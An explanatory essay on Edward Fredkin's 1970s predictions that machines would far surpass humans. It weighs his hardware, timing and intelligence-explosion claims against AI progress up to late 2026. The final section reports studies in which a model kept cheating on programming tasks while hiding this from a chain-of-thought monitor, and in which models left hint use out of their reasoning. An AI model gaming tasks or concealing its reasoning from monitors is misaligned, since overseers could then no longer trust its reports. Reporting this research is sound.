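# Edward Fredkin's 1970s Predictions of Machines Far Surpassing Humans

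## Who Fredkin was, and where his predictions are recorded

Edward Fredkin (1934–2023) was an American programmer, entrepreneur and professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the 1970s he predicted that people would build machines far more intelligent than themselves. He expected these machines to pull ahead very quickly once they started to get smart, and to be very hard to control. He wanted society to prepare before the prospect became obvious. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that do what takes intelligence in people, had then been a named field for about twenty years. Fredkin also used the phrase "an artificial intelligence" for a single such machine. The machines he predicted are close to what writers now call superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

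### A programmer among the founders of AI

Fredkin learned to program in the US Air Force. In 1956 the Air Force sent him to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to test SAGE, an air-defence system in which computers combined data from many radars so that fighters could intercept Soviet bombers. The tests slipped by a year, which Fredkin spent learning programming and hardware design. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer who knew Fredkin for forty years, estimates in his long biographical essay *Programmer of the Universe* that there were only a few hundred programmers in the world at the time. Much of the essay rests on stories that Fredkin told.

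At Lincoln Laboratory, Fredkin devised the trie, a way of storing words as branching paths of letters so that a computer can find any word quickly. He looked for someone who could judge the idea and found John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the 1956 conference that gave AI its name. McCarthy read the pages and told Fredkin, with some irritation, that he had had the same idea but never written it down. The two stayed friends for the rest of McCarthy's life. Fredkin also came to know Marvin Minsky, who would lead much of the AI research at MIT.

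Fredkin next worked for Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics firm, where the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted somebody to teach the staff about computers. According to the Computer History Museum's *Ed Fredkin*, the firm bought a PDP-1 on his recommendation. Fredkin used this small, fast computer, which a person could work with directly, to put into practice McCarthy's idea of time-sharing. He explained the method in the trade magazine *Computers and Automation* (1963). The computer runs one user's program for perhaps 20 milliseconds, stores it, loads the next user's program, and eventually returns to the first. The PDP-1 had too little memory to hold everybody's program at once, so Fredkin and his colleagues copied the entire memory onto a magnetic drum and read in another program within a single turn of the drum. That was fast enough for about 20 people to share the machine.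 Fredkin credited McCarthy with nearly all the basic requirements of such a system.

In 1961 he left BBN and founded Information International, which built machines to read scientific and military film by computer. Minsky and McCarthy joined as board members and consultants. By 1964 the company was also proposing a new version of LISP, McCarthy's programming language, and had a project on "inductive inference", in which a computer had to work out how a sequence continued. The company's stock-market listing in 1969 made Fredkin rich. By then he was at MIT, where Minsky and Licklider had persuaded the electrical engineering department to take him on as a visiting professor in 1968. He then became a tenured full professor, although he had no degree. From 1971 to 1974 he directed Project MAC, the MIT computing laboratory that later became the Laboratory for Computer Science.

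Few people were better placed than Fredkin to judge where computing was going. He had worked in it almost from the start, knew both hardware and programs, and had run a business that depended on what computers could do for a given price. He had less standing on how to make a machine think. In *Turing's Prophecy*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) lists the programs that established AI's reputation in the 1960s and around 1970, among them Thomas Evans's solver of geometric analogies from IQ tests, Daniel Bobrow's solver of algebra word problems, Richard Greenblatt's chess player and Terry Winograd's program for conversing about coloured blocks. All four came out of MIT, and Fredkin wrote none of them. Wolfram found that he had not been "very central" to the intellectual life around Project MAC. A well-known collection of 191 mathematical and programming tricks from MIT's AI laboratory credits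 him with two, both about numbers.

The Computer History Museum describes Fredkin as a recognised authority on AI, with work in computer vision and chess, but the inventions it names are in other areas: the trie, and two contributions to reversible computing, the study of computations that can run backwards. A 1975 brochure from the MIT Lab for Computer Science lists AI among his interests, along with problem solving, cellular automata and the use of simple computational models to explain physics. He was well informed about AI and had access to the field's leading figures, but he was not one of the people getting the programs to work.

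In MIT CSAIL's *Edward Fredkin, MIT professor and Project MAC luminary, dies at 88*, his MIT colleague Gerald Sussman called him a creative genius and said that most of the ideas he proposed were not good, but some were "spectacularly good". Wolfram remembers him as a showman who enjoyed presenting outlandish conclusions with complete confidence. For decades Fredkin maintained that the universe is a giant cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, although Wolfram repeatedly told him that known physics ruled this out. The reasons he gave for his forecasts therefore deserve consideration, but his confidence is little evidence that they were right.

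### The record

The main source for the predictions is Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of AI up to the late 1970s. McCorduck interviewed many of the field's leading figures, and printed several passages of Fredkin talking about cheap hardware, the speed of machine thought, machines with goals of their own and his failure to interest other researchers in the danger. He was answering an interviewer, and he mixed arguments, jokes and guesses in a way he might have tidied up in an article. Most readers today see the passages in online excerpts, with ellipses where sentences are missing. These excerpts are good evidence of what he believed, but poorer evidence of how he got from one claim to the next.

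The interview took place no later than 1979, but its exact date is uncertain. In it, Fredkin argues against Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA and later became one of AI's sharpest critics. Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* came out in 1976, and McCorduck devotes part of a chapter to it and the replies it provoked. This fits a date in the second half of the decade, although Weizenbaum had voiced his doubts before the book appeared. In *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) recalled another remark Fredkin made "more than forty years ago", when he was at MIT, that mature AIs would find humans dull and might keep them as pets.

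McCorduck was partial to AI researchers. She had known the field since 1960, says she began as a friendly sceptic, and dedicated her memoir in part to the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, as the dearest of friends. If anything, her partiality makes the Fredkin passages more credible, because she had little reason to make him sound more alarmed than he was.

Fredkin also gave an interview to *The New York Times*, firmly dated to 1977. The newspaper quoted from it in his 2023 obituary, which MIT News credits to Alex Williams, and Philip Greenspun's *Remembering Ed Fredkin* (2023) reproduces the quotation. Fredkin said that AI needed both engineering and science, and that the engineering was already there. He thought that building a machine that thinks better than people did not require fully understanding people: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." The quoted lines confirm that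 he expected machines to surpass humans and was willing to tell a national newspaper so. They don't cover how fast this would happen or how dangerous it might be, and McCorduck's interview is the only 1970s source on those points.

The basic idea was much older than either interview. Fredkin ended his time-sharing article in *Computers and Automation* with a few paragraphs on the far future, where he called AI "a next step in the evolutionary process". He wrote that humans were the prototype of an intellectual creature, as some crawling thing had once been the prototype of a land animal, and that they would look just as primitive beside their successors. He reported that the Nobel prize-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg had tried to guess what species would evolve from mankind and had also arrived at AI. Fredkin predicted that once AI was in the ascendant, human intellectual skills would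 be of little use for solving problems.

These paragraphs are cheerful. Fredkin thought it a distinction for a species to influence evolution, and he adopted Licklider's plan for people and computers to first form a single team and then build AI. He did not ask whether the successors would be safe, or what they would want. So he believed by 1963 that machines would surpass people, and he began to express alarm publicly some time between then and McCorduck's interview.

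Two later items show the same outlook. In March 1982 Fredkin spoke to the BBC, apparently for its science series *Horizon*. In the BBC's clip, *Scientist, Edward Fredkin on historic significance of AI* (1982), which lasts under a minute, he names the creation of the universe, the appearance of life and AI as three great events. He calls the first the biggest and ranks AI equal to the second, describing it as a different kind of life with "possibilities for intellectual achievement that are hard for us to imagine". He does not discuss control of AI in the clip.

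The other item is a quotation that begins "Humans are okay. I'm glad to be one." Kurzweil opened a speech with it in June 1995. In it, Fredkin compares the human mind with human muscle. He says that nobody feels diminished because cranes lift more than people do, and that intellectuals now face a mechanical rival, as manual workers did with the steam hammer. Kurzweil gives no source, and the origin of the quotation remains unknown. It ends with the same three events that Fredkin listed for the BBC, in similar words, although here he ranks all three equally. The similarity suggests that the quotation dates from the early 1980s, perhaps even from the same interview, so it is not good evidence of what he thought in the 1970s.

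Where a statement from the time and a later memory disagree, the earlier one is safer to rely on. In 2014 Fredkin told Wolfram about an evening in 1961 when he, Minsky and McCarthy visited the physicist Richard Feynman and ended up planning a computer system for algebra. Fredkin's own 1963 footnote about the visit lists only Minsky and himself as the visitors. The slip is harmless, but he made it half a century after the event. McCorduck's interview and the *Times* quotation date from the 1970s, so neither depends on what Fredkin later remembered believing.

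### What others expected

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would pass for a person some 30% of the time in short typed conversations, a test now named after him. People who had just seen their own programs succeed set shorter deadlines. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, whose Logic Theorist had proved 38 theorems from a famous treatise on logic, wrote in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Simon later predicted, as Kurzweil recounts, that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Licklider was more guarded. In a 1960 article excerpted by Today in Science History, he cited a study group that expected machines to be doing much military thinking on their own by about 1980. He reckoned that this left some fifteen years for people and computers to work in partnership, but added that the fifteen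 "may be 10 or 500".

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo people at every intellectual activity. He first guessed that it would arrive in 1978, and later moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, so the figure is poor evidence of his opinion. McCarthy answered the same question with "five to 500 years", a range so wide that it is barely a prediction, though it may have been the most honest answer.

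A 1972 survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie is a better guide to ordinary opinion. Of the 67 computer scientists surveyed, 27% expected human-level AI, able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, within 20 years. Another 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it later (the figures are rounded). Nearly six in ten thus expected it by 2022. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that the profession did not think the goal absurd.

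Enthusiasm nevertheless declined in the years around that survey. Simon and Newell's 1968 deadline for a computer chess champion passed without one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking the field's promises since 1965, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British research council a report so unfavourable that AI research in the country lost much of its funding. According to Kurzweil, the problems everybody had thought hard, such as proving theorems or playing respectable chess, had turned out to be fairly easy, while programs could not do what any five-year-old can, such as tell a dog from a cat. Winograd's program understood English very well, but only in conversations about coloured blocks. By the middle of the decade most researchers had become cautious, especially about predicting dates.

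Fredkin was speaking against this mood. Judging by Michie's figures, his belief that human-level AI would come was fairly ordinary. But he was unusual in continuing to talk publicly about machines far beyond that level, and in treating them as something to prepare for, when the profession had just embarrassed itself with forecasts and his own colleagues were asking him to wait. Students had doubts too. Around 1980 Greenspun, then an MIT undergraduate, told Fredkin that AI research was pointless because it needed computers a thousand times more powerful than those of the day.

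## How soon, on what hardware and built by whom

Fredkin did not accept Greenspun's objection that computers were a thousand times too weak. The VAX-11/780, the machine people dreamed of having in 1980, cost about $500,000 and had 8 megabytes of memory. As Greenspun remembers the conversation, Fredkin thought that one VAX might be enough for a full AI if somebody discovered how to do it. Fredkin was usually vague about dates, perhaps because nobody can predict when such a discovery will come.

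### What he said about timing

Fredkin predicted that cheap hardware would come soon, but he gave no date for superhuman machines. In McCorduck's interview he said that anybody would have the hardware for AI "pretty soon", and that "very soon" a researcher would no longer need a laboratory with big government funding, which he called a temporary phase. He said artificial intelligences with goals of their own would come "eventually", whatever people did, although there might be a way to postpone them. The *Times* obituary quotes another line of his that begins "In the distant future", which is no more precise. Readers can easily confuse the two predictions because he moves from one to the other within a few sentences, and because he thought a clever person might build the machine at any moment once the hardware was cheap.

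Fredkin's forecast that machines would "eventually" far surpass humans had no date, so it cannot turn out early or late. Only a demonstration that such machines are impossible would refute it. By contrast, I. J. Good first guessed that his ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and by January 1979 that guess had clearly failed. Giving no date spared Fredkin the embarrassment Simon suffered, but it also means he earns little credit for timing now that such machines look close.

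He did give dates on one occasion, around the time of the interview. SNAC's *McCorduck, Pamela, 1940-* (2016), an entry in an online catalogue of archives, dates McCorduck's interviews with 36 scientists, including Fredkin, to 1974 and 1975. Fredkin spent most of the 1974–75 academic year at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and in March 1975 he spoke at a workshop there on robots. In the excerpt printed in Caltech's *Speaking . . . Robotics*, he said that a useful and economical household robot could be made "almost immediately" and that in 20 to 25 years there would be robots or autonomous machines "doing things beyond our expectations".

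Fredkin had worked out the household robot in some detail. The owner would attach a handle to it and vacuum a room, and the robot would later repeat the route by itself, calling on "a big computer downtown" when it needed one. At night it would watch for fires, burst pipes and burglars. If it saw a burglar, it would crouch in a dark corner and bark. Fredkin thought the robot could sell for $25,000, less than the cost of a domestic servant. He guessed that sales over 30 years would exceed a trillion dollars, an estimate he called conservative. A trillion dollars in sales would mean 40 million robots at the opening price.

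The trillion-dollar forecast was far too high. The first robot vacuum cleaner to sell in large numbers, iRobot's Roomba, appeared in 2002 at about $200, and by 2005 the whole business had earned nowhere near a trillion dollars. The forecast for 1995 to 2000 is harder to judge because Fredkin did not say whose expectations the machines would exceed. His example was modest: a tractor that could more or less take care of itself and detect when a bearing needed oil. From 1996, American regulators required new cars to monitor their own emissions equipment and report faults, which is fairly close to what he described. Nothing in the talk suggests he expected superintelligence by 2000.

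At the same workshop, L. Stephen Coles of the Stanford Research Institute predicted that it would take 50 to 100 years for an intelligent computer to communicate with people in a respectable subset of ordinary language. ChatGPT was doing so in 2022, three years before the start of his range. Coles's more cautious estimate was much closer than the numbers Fredkin did give.

### The five-dollar machine

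Fredkin predicted that a paper boy would one day be able to save up for a month and buy a computer good enough for AI. He based this on one price comparison, telling McCorduck that for five dollars he could buy a machine better than one that had cost five million dollars twenty years before.

A fall from five million to five is a factor of a million, or about 20 halvings, so the price of a given amount of computing would have had to halve every year for 20 years. That is unusually fast. Over 20 years, a price that halves every 24 months falls about 1,000-fold, and one that halves every 18 months falls about 10,000-fold. In his 1995 speech, Kurzweil estimated that computer memory had become about 16,000 times cheaper over the previous 20 years, which means its price halved every 17 months. The fall implied by Fredkin's figures is some 60 times greater. He may have had in mind a rule then current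 in the chip industry. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, had observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he did not slow his forecast to a doubling every two years until 1975.

Fredkin's two prices exaggerate how much cheaper computers had become. If he was speaking in 1974 or 1975, "twenty years ago" means the mid-1950s. Five million dollars was a high price for a computer then. The UNIVAC I, the first American machine on general sale, cost somewhat over a million, and IBM's 7090 of 1959 cost about $2.9 million. Five dollars was too low even for a good processor chip. The MOS 6502 astonished engineers in 1975 with its price of $25. The chip could carry out a few hundred thousand instructions a second, against about 2,000 for the UNIVAC, although each instruction did less. But its buyer still needed memory, a keyboard, a screen and a power supply,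 while the price of a 1950s computer included the equivalent parts.

It is fairer to compare one complete computer with another. In 1977 Radio Shack began selling the TRS-80, a home computer with a screen, for $600. A fall from $5 million to $600 is about 8,000-fold, or 13 halvings in 20 years. That is one halving every 18 months, an ordinary rate for the industry. The remaining factor of about a hundred in Fredkin's figure comes from comparing a chip with a complete computer.

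The error barely affects his conclusion, because if prices halve every 18 months, a hundredfold mistake in price shifts a forecast by only about ten years. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Ed Fredkin* (2006), he recalls that at 16 he earned several hundred dollars a month from a huge paper route, which he covered by car from two or three in the morning. Consumer prices somewhat more than doubled between then and 1977, so a boy with an equally good route could have bought a TRS-80 with about a month's earnings. Most paper boys earned much less and would have had to save longer, but Fredkin was right that ordinary people would be able to afford computers "pretty soon".

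Fredkin was badly wrong that such a computer was "the necessary hardware to do AI", but so were other respected researchers. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, quotes Minsky as saying in 1961 that the IBM 704, a mid-1950s machine, might with more memory be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though Minsky added that he doubted it.

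Today's language models give some idea of the shortfall. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which its makers adjust in training. A model with ten billion parameters, which is small by present standards, performs roughly 20 billion arithmetic operations, two per parameter, for every word or part of a word it produces. The VAX ran about a million instructions a second, so it would have needed five and a half hours for each word, and its memory could hold only about a thousandth of the model. Training takes far more computation. OpenAI reported that GPT-3, its 2020 model, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which would have taken a VAX ten billion years. Greenspun calculates that an NVIDIA AI machine with about the same nominal price as the VAX does 32 billion times as many operations a second. He concludes that both men were wrong, since his own factor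 of a thousand was also far too small.

A commenter on Greenspun's page recalls that sceptics used to reply that if speed were the only problem, researchers should be able to produce a computer that was very intelligent but slow. That follows only if somebody could write the intelligent program first and run it afterwards. With the methods that eventually worked, researchers get the program by training it, and they would never have finished the training on 1980 hardware.

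These figures apply only to the methods people have found. Nobody has proved that a program small enough to run on a VAX must be stupid, and a better idea might enormously reduce the hardware needed. But researchers have had strong commercial reasons to look for one for more than forty years, and the most capable systems have become larger.

### "Even a kid working by himself"

Fredkin worried most that once hardware was cheap enough for anyone to own a sufficient computer, "some Newton-like person, even a kid working by himself", might develop AI in private, drawing on what others had published. When he later talked to Greenspun, he described the kid as being in Brazil. His argument holds only if a private person can afford the hardware and one exceptional mind can solve the remaining problem.

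In a 1977 article quoted by Muehlhauser, McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, and that the requirement was "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. In 1962, Good had estimated that his machine would cost 10^8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, to within a factor of ten either way.

The history of the field supports Fredkin more than one might expect, since a few people found some of the decisive ideas with hardware that a determined individual could buy or rent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained an image-recognition program called AlexNet in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. He had two co-authors, and the program's success did much to start the present boom. In 2017 eight researchers published the transformer, the design on which most current language models rely. They worked at Google,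 but they trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight processors, which a modest university group could have paid for.

None of these people got an AI of the kind Fredkin meant this way. Getting one took companies willing to spend many thousands of times as much on the same ideas. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, spent about half a billion dollars to train Grok 4, its leading model of 2025. That is almost exactly Good's figure, although a dollar was worth about ten times as much when he gave it.

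That cost covers only one model, and the companies also have to pay for earlier experiments and for data centres. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. McCarthy's figure of three-tenths of a Manhattan Project, roughly $10 billion in today's money, was therefore too low.

The strongest public models of late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the nearest challengers are Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. Fredkin was right that the big government laboratory was a temporary phase, but what replaced it was far bigger, not smaller as he had expected.

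Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is very expensive, but running a finished model is cheap. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, as Moonshot does for its Kimi models, and anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models. The best of them trail the best closed models by some months. The largest need a server with several specialised processors, which an individual can rent by the hour, and smaller ones run on a good laptop.

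The paper boy therefore gets his AI for about the price Fredkin expected, but it is a copy of something that a well-funded company has already built, and other companies have had better versions for months. Fredkin feared that a private person would be the first to build such an AI and that nobody would know. As long as capability depends on the scale of training, companies are likely to build it before any private person does. A method that needed a tiny fraction of today's computing would change this, and nobody can rule one out.

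### The chess prize

In 1980 Fredkin put up money for a more limited goal. The Fredkin Prize, administered by Carnegie Mellon University, promised $100,000 to the makers of the first computer to beat the world chess champion. According to the Minneapolis Star Tribune, interest on the money paid for other prizes. One of these, $5,000 for the first program to play at master level, went to Bell Laboratories' Belle in 1983. The main prize had no deadline, so it doesn't show when Fredkin expected a computer to win. The Star Tribune article, apparently from the early 1980s, reported that many experts expected a computer champion in "10 years or 20 or 30 or longer".

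A machine called Deep Thought won the intermediate award of $10,000, which Time described as an award for the first computer to achieve a grandmaster rating. Deep Thought was then less than a year old and had just beaten the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen. In May 1997, 17 years after the prize was founded, Deep Thought's successor, IBM's Deep Blue, defeated the champion Garry Kasparov, and Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane received the $100,000.

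Hsu and Campbell began Deep Thought as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon with very little money, which is close to Fredkin's picture of the inventor outside the big laboratory. To build a machine that could beat the world champion, they joined IBM, which paid for years of work and for hundreds of special-purpose chips that together examined about 200 million positions a second. AlexNet and the transformer led to the frontier models in a similar way.

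Chess turned out to be a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI, because Deep Blue played better than any human but could do nothing else. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck recalled that the first AI researchers believed anyone who understood the essence of great chess playing would have understood the core of human intellectual behaviour.

### How near human-level AI is in late 2026

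Unlike Deep Blue, which only played chess, current models are general, and the question is how much of a skilled person's work they can do. They write a large share of the code at the companies that build them. As early as July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Yet models still make elementary mistakes that few people would, for instance in reading diagrams.

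Fredkin and his contemporaries generally spoke as if machine intelligence would rise along a single scale and pass the human level at some moment. The models of 2026 are far above that level in some kinds of work and still below it in others, so it is hard to agree on when they will have passed it.

Forecasters disagree about the timing. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI overtaking the best human researchers during 2027. The researcher Ege Erdil expects the full automation of human work to come considerably later.

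Even if human-level AI arrives in 2027, that will be 52 years after Fredkin's talk at Caltech. That date or any later one would fit the forecast of the 42% in Michie's survey who in 1972 expected it to take more than half a century.

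## How fast machines would pull ahead, and whether we could follow them

Fredkin expected machines far beyond human understanding to follow very soon after the first smart ones. "Once artificial intelligences start getting smart," he told McCorduck, "they're going to be very smart very fast." He thought they would need only hours for what had taken human societies tens of thousands of years. If this happened at Stanford University, the AI laboratory McCarthy ran there might suddenly hold immense power. Fredkin worried that the laboratory, rather than the United States, might take over the world.

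### Hours instead of millennia

Fredkin offers no calculation for the hours. The closest he comes is a remark elsewhere in the interview about a machine "a million times smarter than you". If that means thinking a million times faster, the machine would complete 10,000 years of thought in about 3.7 days. To finish in ten hours, it would have to run about nine million times faster than a person, and "tens of thousands" of years would require a speed a few times higher than that.

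By the crude measure of words produced per second, language models in 2025 were between 15 and 1,000 times faster than people, far short of a million times. People speak two or three words a second. Most leading models wrote roughly 50 to 200 words or parts of words a second, and the chip company Cerebras reached about 3,000 with a mid-sized open-weight model. The difference in hardware speed is much larger, which makes a figure like a million seem plausible. A nerve cell fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor goes through several billion cycles, but a program uses an enormous number of those cycles for each step of thought.

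Comparing one machine with whole societies also overstates the machine's advantage. After 3.7 days at a million times human speed, it has done 10,000 years of thinking by one person. The Population Reference Bureau, an American demographic institute, estimates that about 108 billion people have been born since 8000 BC. At an average of 25 years each, they lived nearly three trillion years, and matching that in 3.7 days would take about 270 million of Fredkin's machines. People spent most of those years farming and had the same thoughts over and over, so a fair figure is much lower, though still well above one machine.

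Faster thinking saves time only where thinking was the obstacle. Harvests, voyages and experiments take just as long however fast the observer thinks. A fast thinker with poor ideas also reaches the same dead ends as a slow one, but sooner. Fredkin's argument therefore depends on machines thinking better as well as faster, since only better thinking would make them "very smart". Better thinking could also save far more time than speed, because a good enough thinker would skip most of the false starts that fill human history.

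### Machines that design better machines

I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a still better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machines' abilities.

In the printed passages, Fredkin predicts how long machines will take to go from starting to get smart to being very smart, but he doesn't explain how this will happen. He may have taken Good's mechanism for granted, or explained it in a sentence that McCorduck cut. Good's argument is the natural one to support his forecast.

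Good's argument does not establish a timescale of hours, though. Even if a machine can design a better one, the argument doesn't specify how much better it will be or how long the work will take. Suppose the first improvement takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then any number of improvements fit into two years. If each takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy ideas have been used up, the first five take 31 years. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky analysed Good's argument at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He treated the pace of improvement as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence, and considered it an open problem.

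Yudkowsky also distinguished a local explosion, inside one project, from a distributed one that many projects share. Fredkin's Stanford example is local. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008, expected improvements to spread among many competitors, so that no single laboratory would control the world.

### What has happened so far

On any ordinary reading of "start getting smart", AI had started by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. More than three years later, AI is far more capable, but the progress came through dozens of models from several competing companies, and no laboratory gained sudden power over the rest. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later. Taken literally, Fredkin's forecast has failed. It can still come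 true if "smart" means able to carry out AI research without people, which no machine can do yet.

The relevant evidence for that version is how much AI already speeds up AI research, and the companies' accounts differ. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, lists as its first finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" covers the whole path from an idea to a finished model. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code, but people had to repeatedly guide or add to about 88% of code changes.

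On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview in which the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own. The two statements can both be true, since AI may do much of the work on new models while the overall pace hardly changes. The four releases are weak evidence either way because they were variants that traded speed against depth. A company also has some reason to play down acceleration in a safety report and to exaggerate it in a newspaper interview.

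METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal performance data, staffing and surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

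The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) carries a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the attribution to AI largely on trust. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had warned in March, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research.

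The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in response to METR's figures. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted those figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

A doubling is small beside Fredkin's millions, but it may require a much larger change in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to go twice as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computers on which to test ideas. If the two matter equally, so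 that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, tripling that rate with the same computers takes nine times the labour.

Cotra's range at this stage is four to nine times, but she settles on roughly ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She calls the figure very uncertain.

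The same square-root rule counts against Fredkin's prediction of hours. Machines that did a million times the labour of today's researchers, with no more computers for experiments, would make discoveries only a thousand times faster, so they would need ten years to make 10,000 years' worth of discoveries at today's pace. Nobody knows whether the rule holds so far from ordinary conditions, but some limit of this kind is likely as long as new ideas need testing. Training a frontier model also takes weeks or months at present, so a machine that designed its successor in an afternoon would still have to wait that long for it to be trained.

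### Why a slow start could still end suddenly

The gradual rise so far is weaker evidence against a sudden one than it seems. Suppose people do a tenth of the work of developing a model and AI does the rest instantly. Development is then only ten times faster, because the people's tenth takes as long as before. If their share falls to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundred times. The limit disappears only when the work never has to wait for a person, so most of the acceleration from automation comes near the end. Judging by its 88% figure, Google's laboratory is still some way from that point.

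Competition might not prevent a local explosion either. At today's pace, a three-month lead over rival laboratories is small. But if the leader's research then ran ten times faster while its rivals' did not, it would make two and a half years of progress at the old rate in the next three months. Hanson's point is that rivals with similar models would speed up too, but to keep up they would have to reach the threshold soon after the leader.

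None of this makes a sudden rise likely. We would see a steady climb whether or not an explosion was coming. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which keeps the possibility of an explosion open for longer than a few months but doesn't support the idea that machines would pull ahead within hours.

### Sam and George

Fredkin illustrated the gap in speed with two artificial intelligences called Sam and George. He guessed that when they wanted to talk, they would "get right next to each other" for very wide-band communication. If a person knocked on Sam and asked what they were talking about, Sam could only answer, "Things in general," because before the question was finished, Sam would probably have said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said in their lives.

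The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. In a 2007 study, Matthias Mehl and colleagues had some 400 university students wear recorders and found that they spoke about 16,000 words a day. Many people in the past died as small children, so 20 years of speech is a reasonable average. Multiplying these gives 1.4 × 10¹⁹ words spoken in all of human history, or roughly ten billion billion. The students may have been unusually talkative, but halving their daily count would make little difference.

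With good compression, an English word takes up about ten bits, so everything people have ever said comes to around 10²⁰ bits. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 AI processors announced in 2024, can move about 10¹⁵ bits a second among its processors. It would need 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours, to send all that speech, while Fredkin allowed a second or two. Since 2016, NVIDIA has doubled the speed of these links a little more often than every two and a half years. If that pace continued, the hardware would reach the speed Fredkin imagined for Sam and George in about 40 years.

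Sam would also have to compose its messages, which is much harder than sending them. NVIDIA reported that one cabinet of AI processors could produce 1.5 million words or parts of words a second with a particular open-weight model. At that rate, it would take nearly 300,000 years to compose as much as people have ever said. Fredkin was right that machines would be placed close together to communicate. Engineers pack AI processors tightly into one cabinet because short cables carry more data for less power.

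Fredkin concluded from the example that machines and people would hardly communicate "unless the machines condescend to talk to us". So far the opposite has happened, and more than a billion people now converse with models that developers trained on human writing and then trained further to answer people. Fredkin imagined a machine mind that developed separately from ours and found us dull, and he did not foresee that learning human language might be the way to build one.

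A difference in speed is not a great obstacle to conversation. To a machine a million times faster than a person, a ten-second question would seem to last almost four months, but the machine could do other work in the meantime, just as Fredkin's PDP-1 had served several slow typists by switching between them. Future machines with goals of their own might not choose to talk with people, and the polite behavior of present models is poor evidence of whether they would.

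### Can people still read what machines think?

Sam's answer raises a harder problem than silence, because a machine may talk to us freely and still leave out what matters. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read these steps, and in March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much they help a second model catch the first one cheating on programming tasks. The second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the first model to avoid suspicious thoughts, it kept cheating, and the cheating no longer showed in its chain of thought.

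A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints to the answers in test questions and looked at cases where the hints changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. This is a serious weakness, although a model can easily use a hint without much reasoning. It has more need to write out its reasoning on a task that takes many steps.

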